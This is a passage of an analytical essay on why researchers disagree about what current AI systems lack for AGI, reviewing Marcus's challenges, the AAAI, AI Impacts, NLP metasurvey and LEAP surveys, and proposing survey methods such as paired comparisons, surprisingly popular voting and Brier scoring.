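The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2021 that Cremer's interviews predated GPT-3, and called some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete". Cremer replied that the paper was meant to make readers engage with the position opposite their own. Cremer also said that a year of progress would not settle the disagreement, because nobody's view had rested on a few papers and beliefs that no one could yet test had influenced both sides. By 2023, another commenter thought that most of the barriers on Cremer's list had been overcome.

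This defends the five disputes well, since researchers still argue about planning and intervention more than six years after the interviews. It defends the pessimists less well, because they treated grammar as a sign of a missing insight and were wrong. If their broader views could not be tested, that was a reason to attach predictions to them. As a remedy, the study suggests that pessimists set tasks that would change their minds and optimists try to solve them.

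The record also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. In 2019 the evidence did not settle whether scale alone would be enough for models to learn grammar, though the answer seems obvious now that they write fluent prose. Few of the limitations came with a test or a threshold, so people who call one "overcome" have usually chosen the standard after seeing the result.

Marcus's 2018 paper is more useful here because it also proposed challenges for future systems. They include answering open-ended questions about any video, text or podcast, answering school science questions that require inference, applying what was learned in one game to another, and having a robot put up a tent or build a shelf from the instructions. Current models can answer the school science questions and do much of the comprehension. Transfer between games is unproven, and a robot that can do this kind of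 assembly is still some way off.

Marcus also traced many of his ten challenges to one problem, that networks cannot generalise beyond the space covered by their training examples. If he was right, researchers should have solved those challenges together or not at all, but they have solved only some of them.

This could mean that the challenges had several causes, or that pretraining on most of the public internet covered such a wide range of examples that everyday questions rarely fall outside it. Marcus had considered widening the training examples, but thought this would be more useful for images than for language. If the second explanation is right, the gap he described still exists, and systems should fail wherever few examples are available, such as in the unwritten habits of a single company. Current agents do have trouble there, although a lack of continual learning would also explain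 it.

People often use the obstacles AI has already overcome to argue about the remaining ones. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes Barnett's argument that games, language and mathematics were each solved quickly once somebody applied the right approach, often at large scale, and that acting independently over long tasks could be next. But easier obstacles tend to be overcome first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. Suppose a list has five easy obstacles, each with a 90% chance of being overcome within six years, and five hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, five of the ten are overcome in that time. The five that remain are nearly all hard, so the average chance that one of them is overcome in the next six years is only 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Someone who extrapolated from the first six years would have guessed 50%.

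The calculation assumes that a hard obstacle stays hard, which is often untrue in AI. Mathematics looked hard in 2019 and became much easier once models could learn from checked reasoning. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat models' success with grammar as strong evidence about continual learning.

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's list to a much earlier survey by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI's first decades.

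Of today's candidates, the record counts most against the claim that the network itself must change, because transformers overcame earlier obstacles in grammar, common sense, reading and mathematics. It also counts against the strongest form of the grounding argument, since models learned to answer the question about the carrot and the pin without handling either. It is weaker evidence about learning from experience. Models improved at mathematics partly by learning from the results of their own attempts, as Sutton recommends, but a proof checker gives faster and clearer feedback than work with clients or on a hospital ward does.

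Continual learning is not much like any of the obstacles that AI developers have already overcome. They overcame those by making models better at the task itself, but for continual learning they have mostly built substitutes around a model that does not change. A sceptic and an optimist could settle part of this dispute by each writing down, before the next generation of agents appears, the probability that such an agent will do better in its sixth month on a job than in its first.

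## What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys collect the opinions of hundreds or thousands of researchers, and both sceptics and optimists cite the results as evidence of what the field believes. The results depend heavily on who answered and how the questions were worded. Most of the questions were about whether or when AGI will arrive, not about what current systems lack.

### The 76% who doubted scaling

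The most quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of those who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. AAAI is a scientific society whose members work on everything from neural networks to logic and planning. It surveyed its wider community for a report on the future of the field, written by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

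Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, though few people who quote the figure mention this. About 31% chose embodiment, 36% chose public perceptions of AI, and just over 55% chose reasoning. Press accounts of the AGI result give only the total of 475 respondents. If the AGI theme attracted a share within the same range, between 147 and 261 people answered it, and between 112 and 199 of them were doubters, or 24% to 42% of the whole sample. People who skipped the theme were not asked the question and may have agreed with the doubters.

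Self-selection matters most for the results on embodiment. Of the 31% who chose that theme, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, and 74% called the theme at least somewhat relevant to their own work. AAAI warns that these respondents selected themselves. If only 30% of the people who skipped the theme would have agreed, the figure for the whole sample would be 44%. Agreeing that embodiment is important for research is also a much weaker claim than saying that general intelligence needs a body. Only 20% thought that research on embodied AI requires robots, while 52% called robots merely useful.

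In the reasoning theme, 61.8% of respondents thought that symbolic techniques, such as logic and explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. "Half" is hard to define here. In AlphaGeometry, for example, the deduction engine is most of the system if we count proof steps and very little if we count stored numbers. Only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, so at least 38% thought that half or more of the techniques must be symbolic without thinking that reasoning is formal by definition. They presumably see symbolic methods as a way to make reasoning dependable.

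A smaller survey got a similar result with a similar statement. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 replied. Of these, 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. This is a higher standard than matching people, but it is easier to agree that a paradigm "can" produce something than that it is likely to.

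Field also compared professions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40, people in industry 2.29 and AI safety researchers 3.57. This gap is weak evidence of a deep split between professions, because the safety researchers' averages seem to come from only seven people. Every average that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25/7). If two of them had answered 2 instead of 5, the average would have been 2.71. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

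### How "current approaches" became "language models"

The AAAI wording does not mention language models, but much of the press coverage does. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of the 475 researchers doubted that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI, which changes the subject of the question and treats all 475 as having answered it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* makes the change only in its headline and gives the broader wording in the text. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the doubts as about large language models and later gives the original, broader result. Fortune (2025) words the question correctly but presents the answer as support for LeCun, who had told AFP that scaling up language models would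 not lead to human-level AI.

The substitution does not exaggerate the doubt, because anyone who thinks that scaling current approaches will not reach AGI must think the same of language models. The share who doubt language models is therefore probably at least 76%. But the substitution suggests a different reason for the doubt. A follower of LeCun might expect a scaled-up version of today's world models to reach AGI, and would then disagree with the AAAI statement but agree with Live Science's version. Another respondent might think that the transformer is fine but that systems also need to learn after release. Live Science's version makes this person look like a critic of the architecture.

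RTInsights also reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. This differs from the earlier claims, and language models that run programs may already have the non-neural component these respondents thought necessary.

The Decoder's article presents the survey results alongside a list of current systems' shortcomings, including long-term planning, continual learning, lasting memory of events and causal reasoning. This list is the closest thing in the coverage to an answer about what is missing, but it comes from the report itself, not from the 475 respondents. Rossi's own explanation, in IBM's *Beyond big models*, is that neural networks recognise statistical patterns without understanding concepts, so AGI would also need structured reasoning. Many respondents may agree with her, but the 76% figure is not evidence that they do.

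### Two nearly identical questions, 69 years apart

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, ran the largest survey of this kind in October 2023. They wrote to authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those they contacted. They gave respondents one of two questions at random:

- **Tasks:** when will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
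- **Occupations:** when will machines be able to do this for every occupation?

Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and only by 2116 for occupations.

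The same survey a year earlier, with 738 respondents, gave dates of 2060 and 2164. The two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier over a year that included the release of ChatGPT, but in the later survey the answers to the two nearly equivalent questions were still 69 years apart. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability.

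Grace and colleagues found the result surprising and could not say what caused it. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which directs attention to the hardest cases. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" may bring to mind the unwritten know-how and long projects at which current agents are weakest. If so, the difference partly reflects what respondents think is hard to automate. But the survey did not ask respondents about this, so it is only a guess.

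We therefore cannot use the dates to estimate how far away AGI is to within several decades. They are even less useful for explaining the delay, because a respondent who answered 2116 might have been thinking of a missing idea, slow progress in robotics or the cost of running the machines. In the survey's one question about causes, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade if researchers had had half as much of an input, such as cheap computing, training data or better algorithms. But progress in the next decade may depend on different things.

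### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The NLP Community Metasurvey tested whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, know one another's opinions. In spring 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in the field whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and asked them to predict how many others would agree. About two-thirds of the 480 respondents had recently published several papers at the field's main conferences. This group made up only about 5% of all researchers who had done so.

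One statement was that scaling up existing techniques with the computing power and data that could become available this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they predicted that 47% would. About half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, a share that respondents underestimated.

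Respondents thus thought that nearly half the field believed in scaling, when far fewer of the respondents themselves did. This may be because its supporters were more visible, since they worked at large laboratories whose models were widely discussed. A sceptic who thinks that most colleagues believe in scaling may describe a common opinion as a brave one, and a student may choose a research topic to fit a consensus that does not exist. People who ask experts what the field thinks can also be misled, because the experts' estimates can be wrong by 30 percentage points.

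The majority may have been wrong, since scaling has helped solve many problems that were open in 2022. As with the AAAI question, it is unclear whether the reinforcement learning and tools that developers added count as "existing techniques".

Another pair of statements in the metasurvey comes closer to testing a candidate gap. In response to the first, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing, understand language in some non-trivial sense. When the statement was about a model that also had access to images and other kinds of data, 67% agreed. At least 16% of respondents must therefore have thought that the additional data made the difference. Because the two statements differ only in the model's data, comparing the answers isolates an opinion about grounding. But the answers are about understanding, and, as with Searle's room, denying that a model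 understands does not predict any particular failure.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It asks the same people for forecasts every month to track how their opinions change and later check who was right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters" who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. The economists and policy experts, who made up more than half of the group, were not specialists in how AI systems work.

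In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer independently. Nobody can settle objectively which scenario best matches the world, so the organisers decided that the panel would vote on it in 2030. They asked each panellist to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. This lets them reward accurate forecasters even on a vague question.

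The average expert forecast that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes, but Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because experts with different beliefs about progress can forecast the same share of votes. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but ambiguous, and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. A third might think there is a 46% chance that half the panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. All three would forecast a 23% share on average, but only the second thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

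An average vote share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0 to 46% that at least half the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Some panellists may have taken the question literally and given the most likely share instead of an average, in which case someone who saw a 40% chance of dramatic progress could have written zero.

A reader pointed out the problem online within days of publication. An author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a well-chosen crowd's vote is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. That argument can justify settling the question by a vote, but a share of votes is still not a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report, which now gives the result as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

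Another weakness was that each scenario combined many abilities, and panellists had to pick the best match overall. In the slow scenario, AI assists researchers but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and it can also load a dishwasher in some homes. The proofs of 2026 go well beyond that scenario's description of science, but they don't show whether AI can load a dishwasher. A vote for any scenario in 2030 will not show which abilities arrived.

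The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a question that clearly called for a probability, though still one about the panel's opinion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, 2050 as the middle date. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

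Even precise questions can become outdated quickly. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### When a forecast comes with reasons

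LEAP panellists also explain their forecasts, which makes the project more useful here than surveys that collect only percentages. In August and September 2025, they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

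In their written reasons, panellists disagreed about what was missing. Most of those with high forecasts thought improved language models, paired with proof checkers and human mathematicians, would be enough. Those with low forecasts often argued that the current kind of model could not do it at all. Several wanted "entirely new architectures", and some mentioned hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. One wrote that pattern matching does not extend to the deep creativity such problems need.

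In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the result the next day. The optimists had described almost exactly this combination of a language model, a proof checker and a mathematician who guided the early work. The result counts against the sceptics' reasons as well as their probability estimates, unless Claude contains a new mechanism that Anthropic has not disclosed. Those who had called for hybrid systems can reasonably reply that a language model working with a proof checker is a hybrid. This argument is possible because respondents gave written reasons. An estimate of 10% alone could have come from doubts about the architecture or from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years.

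Respondents can also give the same number for opposite reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that panellists who agreed about the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about the causes. Some attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenues.

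The experts' forecasts were also similar across professions, which supports the same conclusion. Forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists may have absorbed the technical arguments, but it seems at least as likely that most forecasts depend on trends and news that everyone follows, and very little on views about which mechanism AI systems lack.

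### Which surveys asked what is missing

LEAP has come closest to asking experts what AI lacks. In its first survey, panellists described AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. The organisers listed the most common answers, and in the second survey they asked what percentage of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each one is a serious limitation. The results are again forecasts of how experts will vote, and a limitation can be serious without being conceptual. In spring 2026 the organisers also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's published highlights include only the dates, not these answers.

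| Survey | Question closest to "what is missing?" | What an answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NLP metasurvey (2022) | Could a model trained only on text understand language, and could one with other data? | Whether a lack of understanding would limit what a model can do |
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | How much slower would past progress have been with half as much of each input? | Whether future progress needs the same inputs |
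| AAAI (2025) | What share of techniques must be symbolic for human-level reasoning? | How to measure the share, and what the symbolic part would add |
| Field (2025) | Can existing paradigms produce AGI? | What a new paradigm would have to supply |
| LEAP (2025) | How many panellists will call each listed limitation serious in 2030? | Whether a new idea or more resources would remove it |
| LEAP (2026) | What will enable or block AGI by 2040? | Whether the obstacle is an idea or something like money, law or electricity |

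Interviewers have asked more directly what is missing. Besides Cremer's interviews of 2019 and 2020, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked experts inside and outside the organisation which barriers remain between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive work. It also drew on a literature review and a workshop. As of September 2025, it found weaknesses in certain types of task, reliability, adaptability and original insight, and proposed eight indicators for tracking progress on them. It attributed much of the progress so far to more computing power but left open how much of the rest would require fundamental research. The weaknesses it found are mostly capability gaps, and even experts who could answer at length did not settle whether a conceptual gap underlies them.

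The newest large assessment is a panel report rather than a survey. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, convenes a panel every five years to answer the same standing questions. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021. The panel says that scaling is now running into limits of data and computing, which has moved the frontier towards reasoning and the use of more computing at the time of answering. These limits are a shortage of resources rather than a missing idea. The report gives the panel's joint conclusions, so it does not show how many members would have named a conceptual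 gap. It is also not fully independent of the AAAI report, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, was one of the 24 researchers on the AAAI panel.

Even a large majority can be misleading if we don't know people's reasons. Suppose 100 people answer the AAAI question and 76 doubt that scaling will be enough. If their reasons divided equally among the five specific candidate gaps and a belief that "general intelligence" has no definite meaning, each reason would have about 13 supporters. The 24 people who did not share the doubt would then be the largest group, so scaling would be the most popular single answer even though three-quarters of respondents doubted it. The published figure would be the same if all 76 blamed the architecture.

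## How to design a survey that would be informative

In an informative survey, people with different beliefs give different answers. Its results should show whether the 76 doubters all blame the architecture or disagree about the cause. If sceptics and optimists are equally likely to agree with a statement, their agreement is no evidence about which group is right. For example, even someone who expects laboratories to solve continual learning next year can agree that it is an important problem.

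Answers should also be able to turn out wrong, so that people can learn whose answers deserve more weight next time. If a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2047 is wrong, nobody will know for 20 years, so a survey also needs questions that events will settle within a year or two.

### The definition

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that wording can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Fixing the definition therefore removes some of the disagreement and leaves the part that a survey is meant to measure.

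The definition from the spring 2026 LEAP survey is a good starting point because it includes numbers such as 90% of professionals and five times the cost of human labour. Its weakness is that a panel vote decides whether a system meets it. The organisers could instead commit to a procedure, such as drawing 200 tasks at random from a public list of occupations and asking professionals to compare the system's work with a colleague's without knowing which is which.

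It would also help to give a random quarter of respondents a different definition, such as the one based on ten mental abilities. If these respondents rank the gaps differently, part of the dispute about what is missing is about the meaning of AGI. The survey should also ask about gaps and dates separately, since a researcher may understand what systems lack and still be poor at predicting when AGI will arrive.

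### The simplest task that will still fail

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked them to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, the panel tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a new system reached about 70%.

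The words "least impressive" matter because they make respondents name the most modest achievement they still believe AI will not reach. Anyone can safely say that AI will not cure every cancer by 2028. Yudkowsky argues that someone who can use their model of progress to rule things out for ten years should easily be able to rule out much simpler things for two.

A survey about missing ideas should also ask respondents which gap will cause the failure. If an AI system then succeeds at the task, that is some evidence against the gap they named. Respondents could still avoid being proved wrong by naming a very hard task, so a second group should give its own probability of success for each task. If everyone gives a task a 1% chance, we will learn little when systems fail at it. The useful tasks are those to which the proposer gives a much lower probability than the second group does, such as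 5% against 50%.

### Probabilities with and without the gap

Suppose a respondent thinks that continual learning is the main gap. The survey can ask for three numbers: the chance that laboratories will close the gap by 2030 (say 40%), the chance of AGI by 2035 if they do (50%), and the chance if they don't (10%). These imply an overall chance of 26% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). If the respondent has already given 45% for AGI by 2035, the survey software can point out the contradiction. Another respondent might also call continual learning a serious limitation but give 30% and 25% for the two cases. A tick-box would record the same answer for both, although closing the gap would hardly change the second respondent's forecast.

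These numbers do not quite measure what closing the gap would achieve. If laboratories solve continual learning by 2030, they will probably also have had more money and better tools, which bring AGI closer for other reasons. A better question for this purpose is, "Suppose a laboratory publishes a working method tomorrow and nothing else changes. What is the chance of AGI by 2035?" If a respondent who originally said 50% now says 35%, the other 15 points came from the good conditions that would accompany the solution. Nobody can ever score this second answer, because the imagined publication will not happen, so the survey needs both questions.

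### A result that would change the respondent's mind

Respondents should also name a result that would make them doubt their chosen gap, and say how likely that result is. Some will be unable to name one, and the survey should report how many.

Each respondent's probabilities must also be consistent. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI needs a new architecture, gives a transformer a 40% chance of a certain success, and says that this success would cut their confidence to 30%. Their current confidence has to be the average of their confidence after a success and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each. Their confidence after a failure would therefore have to be (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3)/0.6, or about 113%, which is impossible. If they keep the 80%, they must either give the success at most about a 29% chance or accept that it would change their mind less than they said.

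A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a useful follow-up question about how much warning the result would give before AGI arrived. A test that only AGI could pass would convince everyone but give no warning.

### Paired comparisons instead of tick-boxes

If respondents can tick as many gaps as they like, most gaps may get a majority. If they can tick only one, similar options split the vote. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents think the main gap is in learning, with 30 choosing learning from experience and 30 choosing learning after training, while the other 40 choose a new architecture. Architecture then comes first with 40%. In paired comparisons, each respondent sees two gaps and chooses the more important one. If the 60 prefer either kind of learning to a new architecture, each kind beats architecture 60 to 40.

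The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each option a positive weight and assumes that the chance of a respondent choosing A over B is

a/(a + b).

If 70% of respondents prefer A to B, the weights of A and B are in the ratio 7 to 3. If 60% prefer B to C, the weights of B and C are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the three weights are 7, 3 and 2. The model predicts that 7/9 of respondents, or 78%, will prefer A to C. If only 50% do, no set of weights fits all the answers exactly, and the program finds the weights that make the answers as a whole most probable. A large misfit suggests that people use different criteria to compare different pairs.

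Six options make 15 pairs. If 140 respondents each judge five pairs, every pair gets about 47 answers, and the model combines them. One of the six should be "ten times as much computing power with today's methods", so that people who think no idea is missing have an option that fits their view.

A weight of 7 for gap A against 3 for gap B shows only how often people choose A over B, not how much larger A is. The same weights result if every respondent leans towards A with 70% confidence or if 70% are certain of A and 30% are certain of B. The survey should therefore also ask how sure people are, and report the weights separately for each field of research.

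### Predicting what other people will answer

A survey can also ask respondents to predict how the others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the surprisingly popular answer. Suppose a survey asks for the main gap and gets these results.

| Answer | Actual votes | Average prediction | Difference |
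|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| Grounding | 25% | 10% | +15 points |
| All others | 15% | 15% | 0 |

By this rule the answer is grounding, although continual learning has more than twice as many votes.

Suppose grounding would get 25% of the votes if it were the main gap and 5% if it were not. Respondents know this but do not know which case is real. If on average they give a 25% chance to grounding being the main gap, they predict a vote of 10% (0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 5). The actual vote of 25% matches the case in which grounding is the main gap. In practice, a correct answer gets more votes than predicted when most people know the popular argument and a minority knows both that argument and a reason to reject it. In one of the tests by Prelec and colleagues, most people thought that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania and that nearly everyone would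 agree. Those who answered correctly expected to be in the minority.

Surprisingly popular voting, which picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted, made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to rankings and found that even a little information about respondents' predictions helped. It could therefore work alongside paired comparisons.

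The rule fails when respondents misjudge the make-up of their field. If a quarter of the respondents are philosophers and linguists who would choose grounding regardless of the truth, and the computer scientists underestimate how many of them there are, the table looks the same but contains no hidden knowledge. The rule can also pick a wrong majority view. In 2022, most language researchers doubted scaling, and it got far fewer votes than people had predicted, so the rule would have picked the majority's answer, which may have been wrong.

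Respondents also need some knowledge of the subject. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the method with a majority vote on future events. When students predicted American football games, the method was right 51.4% of the time and the majority 53.9%. Among the students who did best on a football quiz, the method was right 60.2% of the time and the majority 59%, a difference of only two or three games out of 216. In a study of elections, the method did worse than the majority among people who called themselves experts (71.8% against 77.3%) and better among those who did well on a quiz (82.7% against 79.6%). Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were more accurate than the method in all three studies.

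Respondents can also manipulate the result. If the quarter who choose grounding each lower their prediction of its vote share by 15 points, the average prediction falls from 10% to about 6%, and grounding's actual share looks even more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions and honest answers to discourage this. For a question about AI, it seems wisest to publish the votes and predictions together, and to treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to read the minority's arguments.

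### Who answers

Low response rates cause more uncertainty than small samples. If 15% of the people invited reply and 60% of those agree with a statement, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on what the others think. A survey that invited 200 people at random, paid them well and persuaded 140 to reply would be more informative than one with thousands of volunteers. If 60% of the 140 agreed, the share among everyone invited would be between 42% and 72%. The ordinary sampling error for 140 replies is about 8 points either way.

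Invitations should go to researchers in every field relevant to a candidate gap, including reinforcement learning, robotics, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy. These fields differ greatly in size, so a simple random sample would consist mostly of machine learning researchers. Sampling equal numbers from each field and reporting their results separately would avoid this. All respondents should answer the same core questions, because results are hard to interpret when people choose their own topics.

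Company staff know about unreleased systems, but their pay and the value of their shares may depend on other people's belief in AGI. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This could mean that the leaders know more or that they have more to gain. Academics also have interests. For example, a researcher who works on symbolic methods benefits if symbols turn out to be the missing idea. It helps to make the survey anonymous and to ask all respondents about their employer, shareholdings and access to unreleased models.

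Knowledge of the specific question matters more than seniority in the field. A short quiz on what current agents can do would show who follows the evidence, but it has to be hard. In the election study by Rutchick and colleagues, 116 of 309 people got every quiz question right, so the researchers had to count more than a third of the sample as experts.

The average of many experts' forecasts is often more reliable than any one expert's forecast. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of 15 treatments in a behavioural experiment, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But these experts were predicting how people would respond to payments and other incentives, which is a much more familiar kind of question than how to build AGI.

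Each respondent's uncertainty is also worth recording. In the LEAP forecasts, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A survey that collects only best guesses misses that second half.

### Repeated waves and the Brier score

If a survey draws new respondents each year, a change in the results may mean that people changed their minds or only that different people replied. Asking the same people the same question avoids this ambiguity, although those who drop out may differ from those who stay. The Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat a question from the first wave of LEAP until the eighth, which shows how easily new questions displace old ones.

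The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades a probability against the outcome. If p is the forecast and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Respondents get the lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is q, their expected score for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

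The median LEAP expert's 10% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 gets a very bad Brier score, 0.81, because AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But if the same expert gave 10% to ten such events and only this one happened, the average score would be 0.09, which is good. A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster, so a survey needs dozens of questions that can be answered early.

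Few records of settled forecasts exist, and Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the field's main weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer either group.

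Questions with early answers may also test a different skill, since a person who can predict next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into which idea current AI systems lack. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, are mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

### Forecasts before an experiment

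*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined a small survey with an experiment that could prove the respondents wrong. The team took the central research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission. Before the experiment, 12 coauthors of the study, who knew the agents' set-up but not the research questions, predicted what would happen.

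| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The paper earns at least a weak acceptance | Median chance of 30% | Both papers rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 said yes | It did, dropping ideas after small, weak tests |
| It gets stuck in errors that it cannot resolve | 9 of 11 expected this | It resolved every obstacle except one software bug |
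| It reports results selectively | 7 of 11 expected this | The researchers found no sign of it |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected this | Both papers exceeded the page limit |

The respondents were right about the overall failure but too pessimistic about the engineering.

They also predicted what would be the most likely cause if the agent failed. Seven chose creativity and judgment, two chose awareness of its own thinking, one chose execution and two chose something else. The result broadly supports the seven who chose creativity and judgment. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But when tests went badly, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of finding a new approach. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their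 model budget unspent. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software had much the same problems.

But nobody can mark the seven as simply right, because the coauthors still disagree about the cause after reading the logs. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief. The researchers also made the "creativity and judgment" category by grouping free-text answers, and it combines two different abilities. A question about an observable result would have been better, such as whether the paper would be accepted if a person gave the agent one good new idea after its first approach failed. A yes would point to a lack of creativity, while a no would suggest that judgment or something else was also missing.

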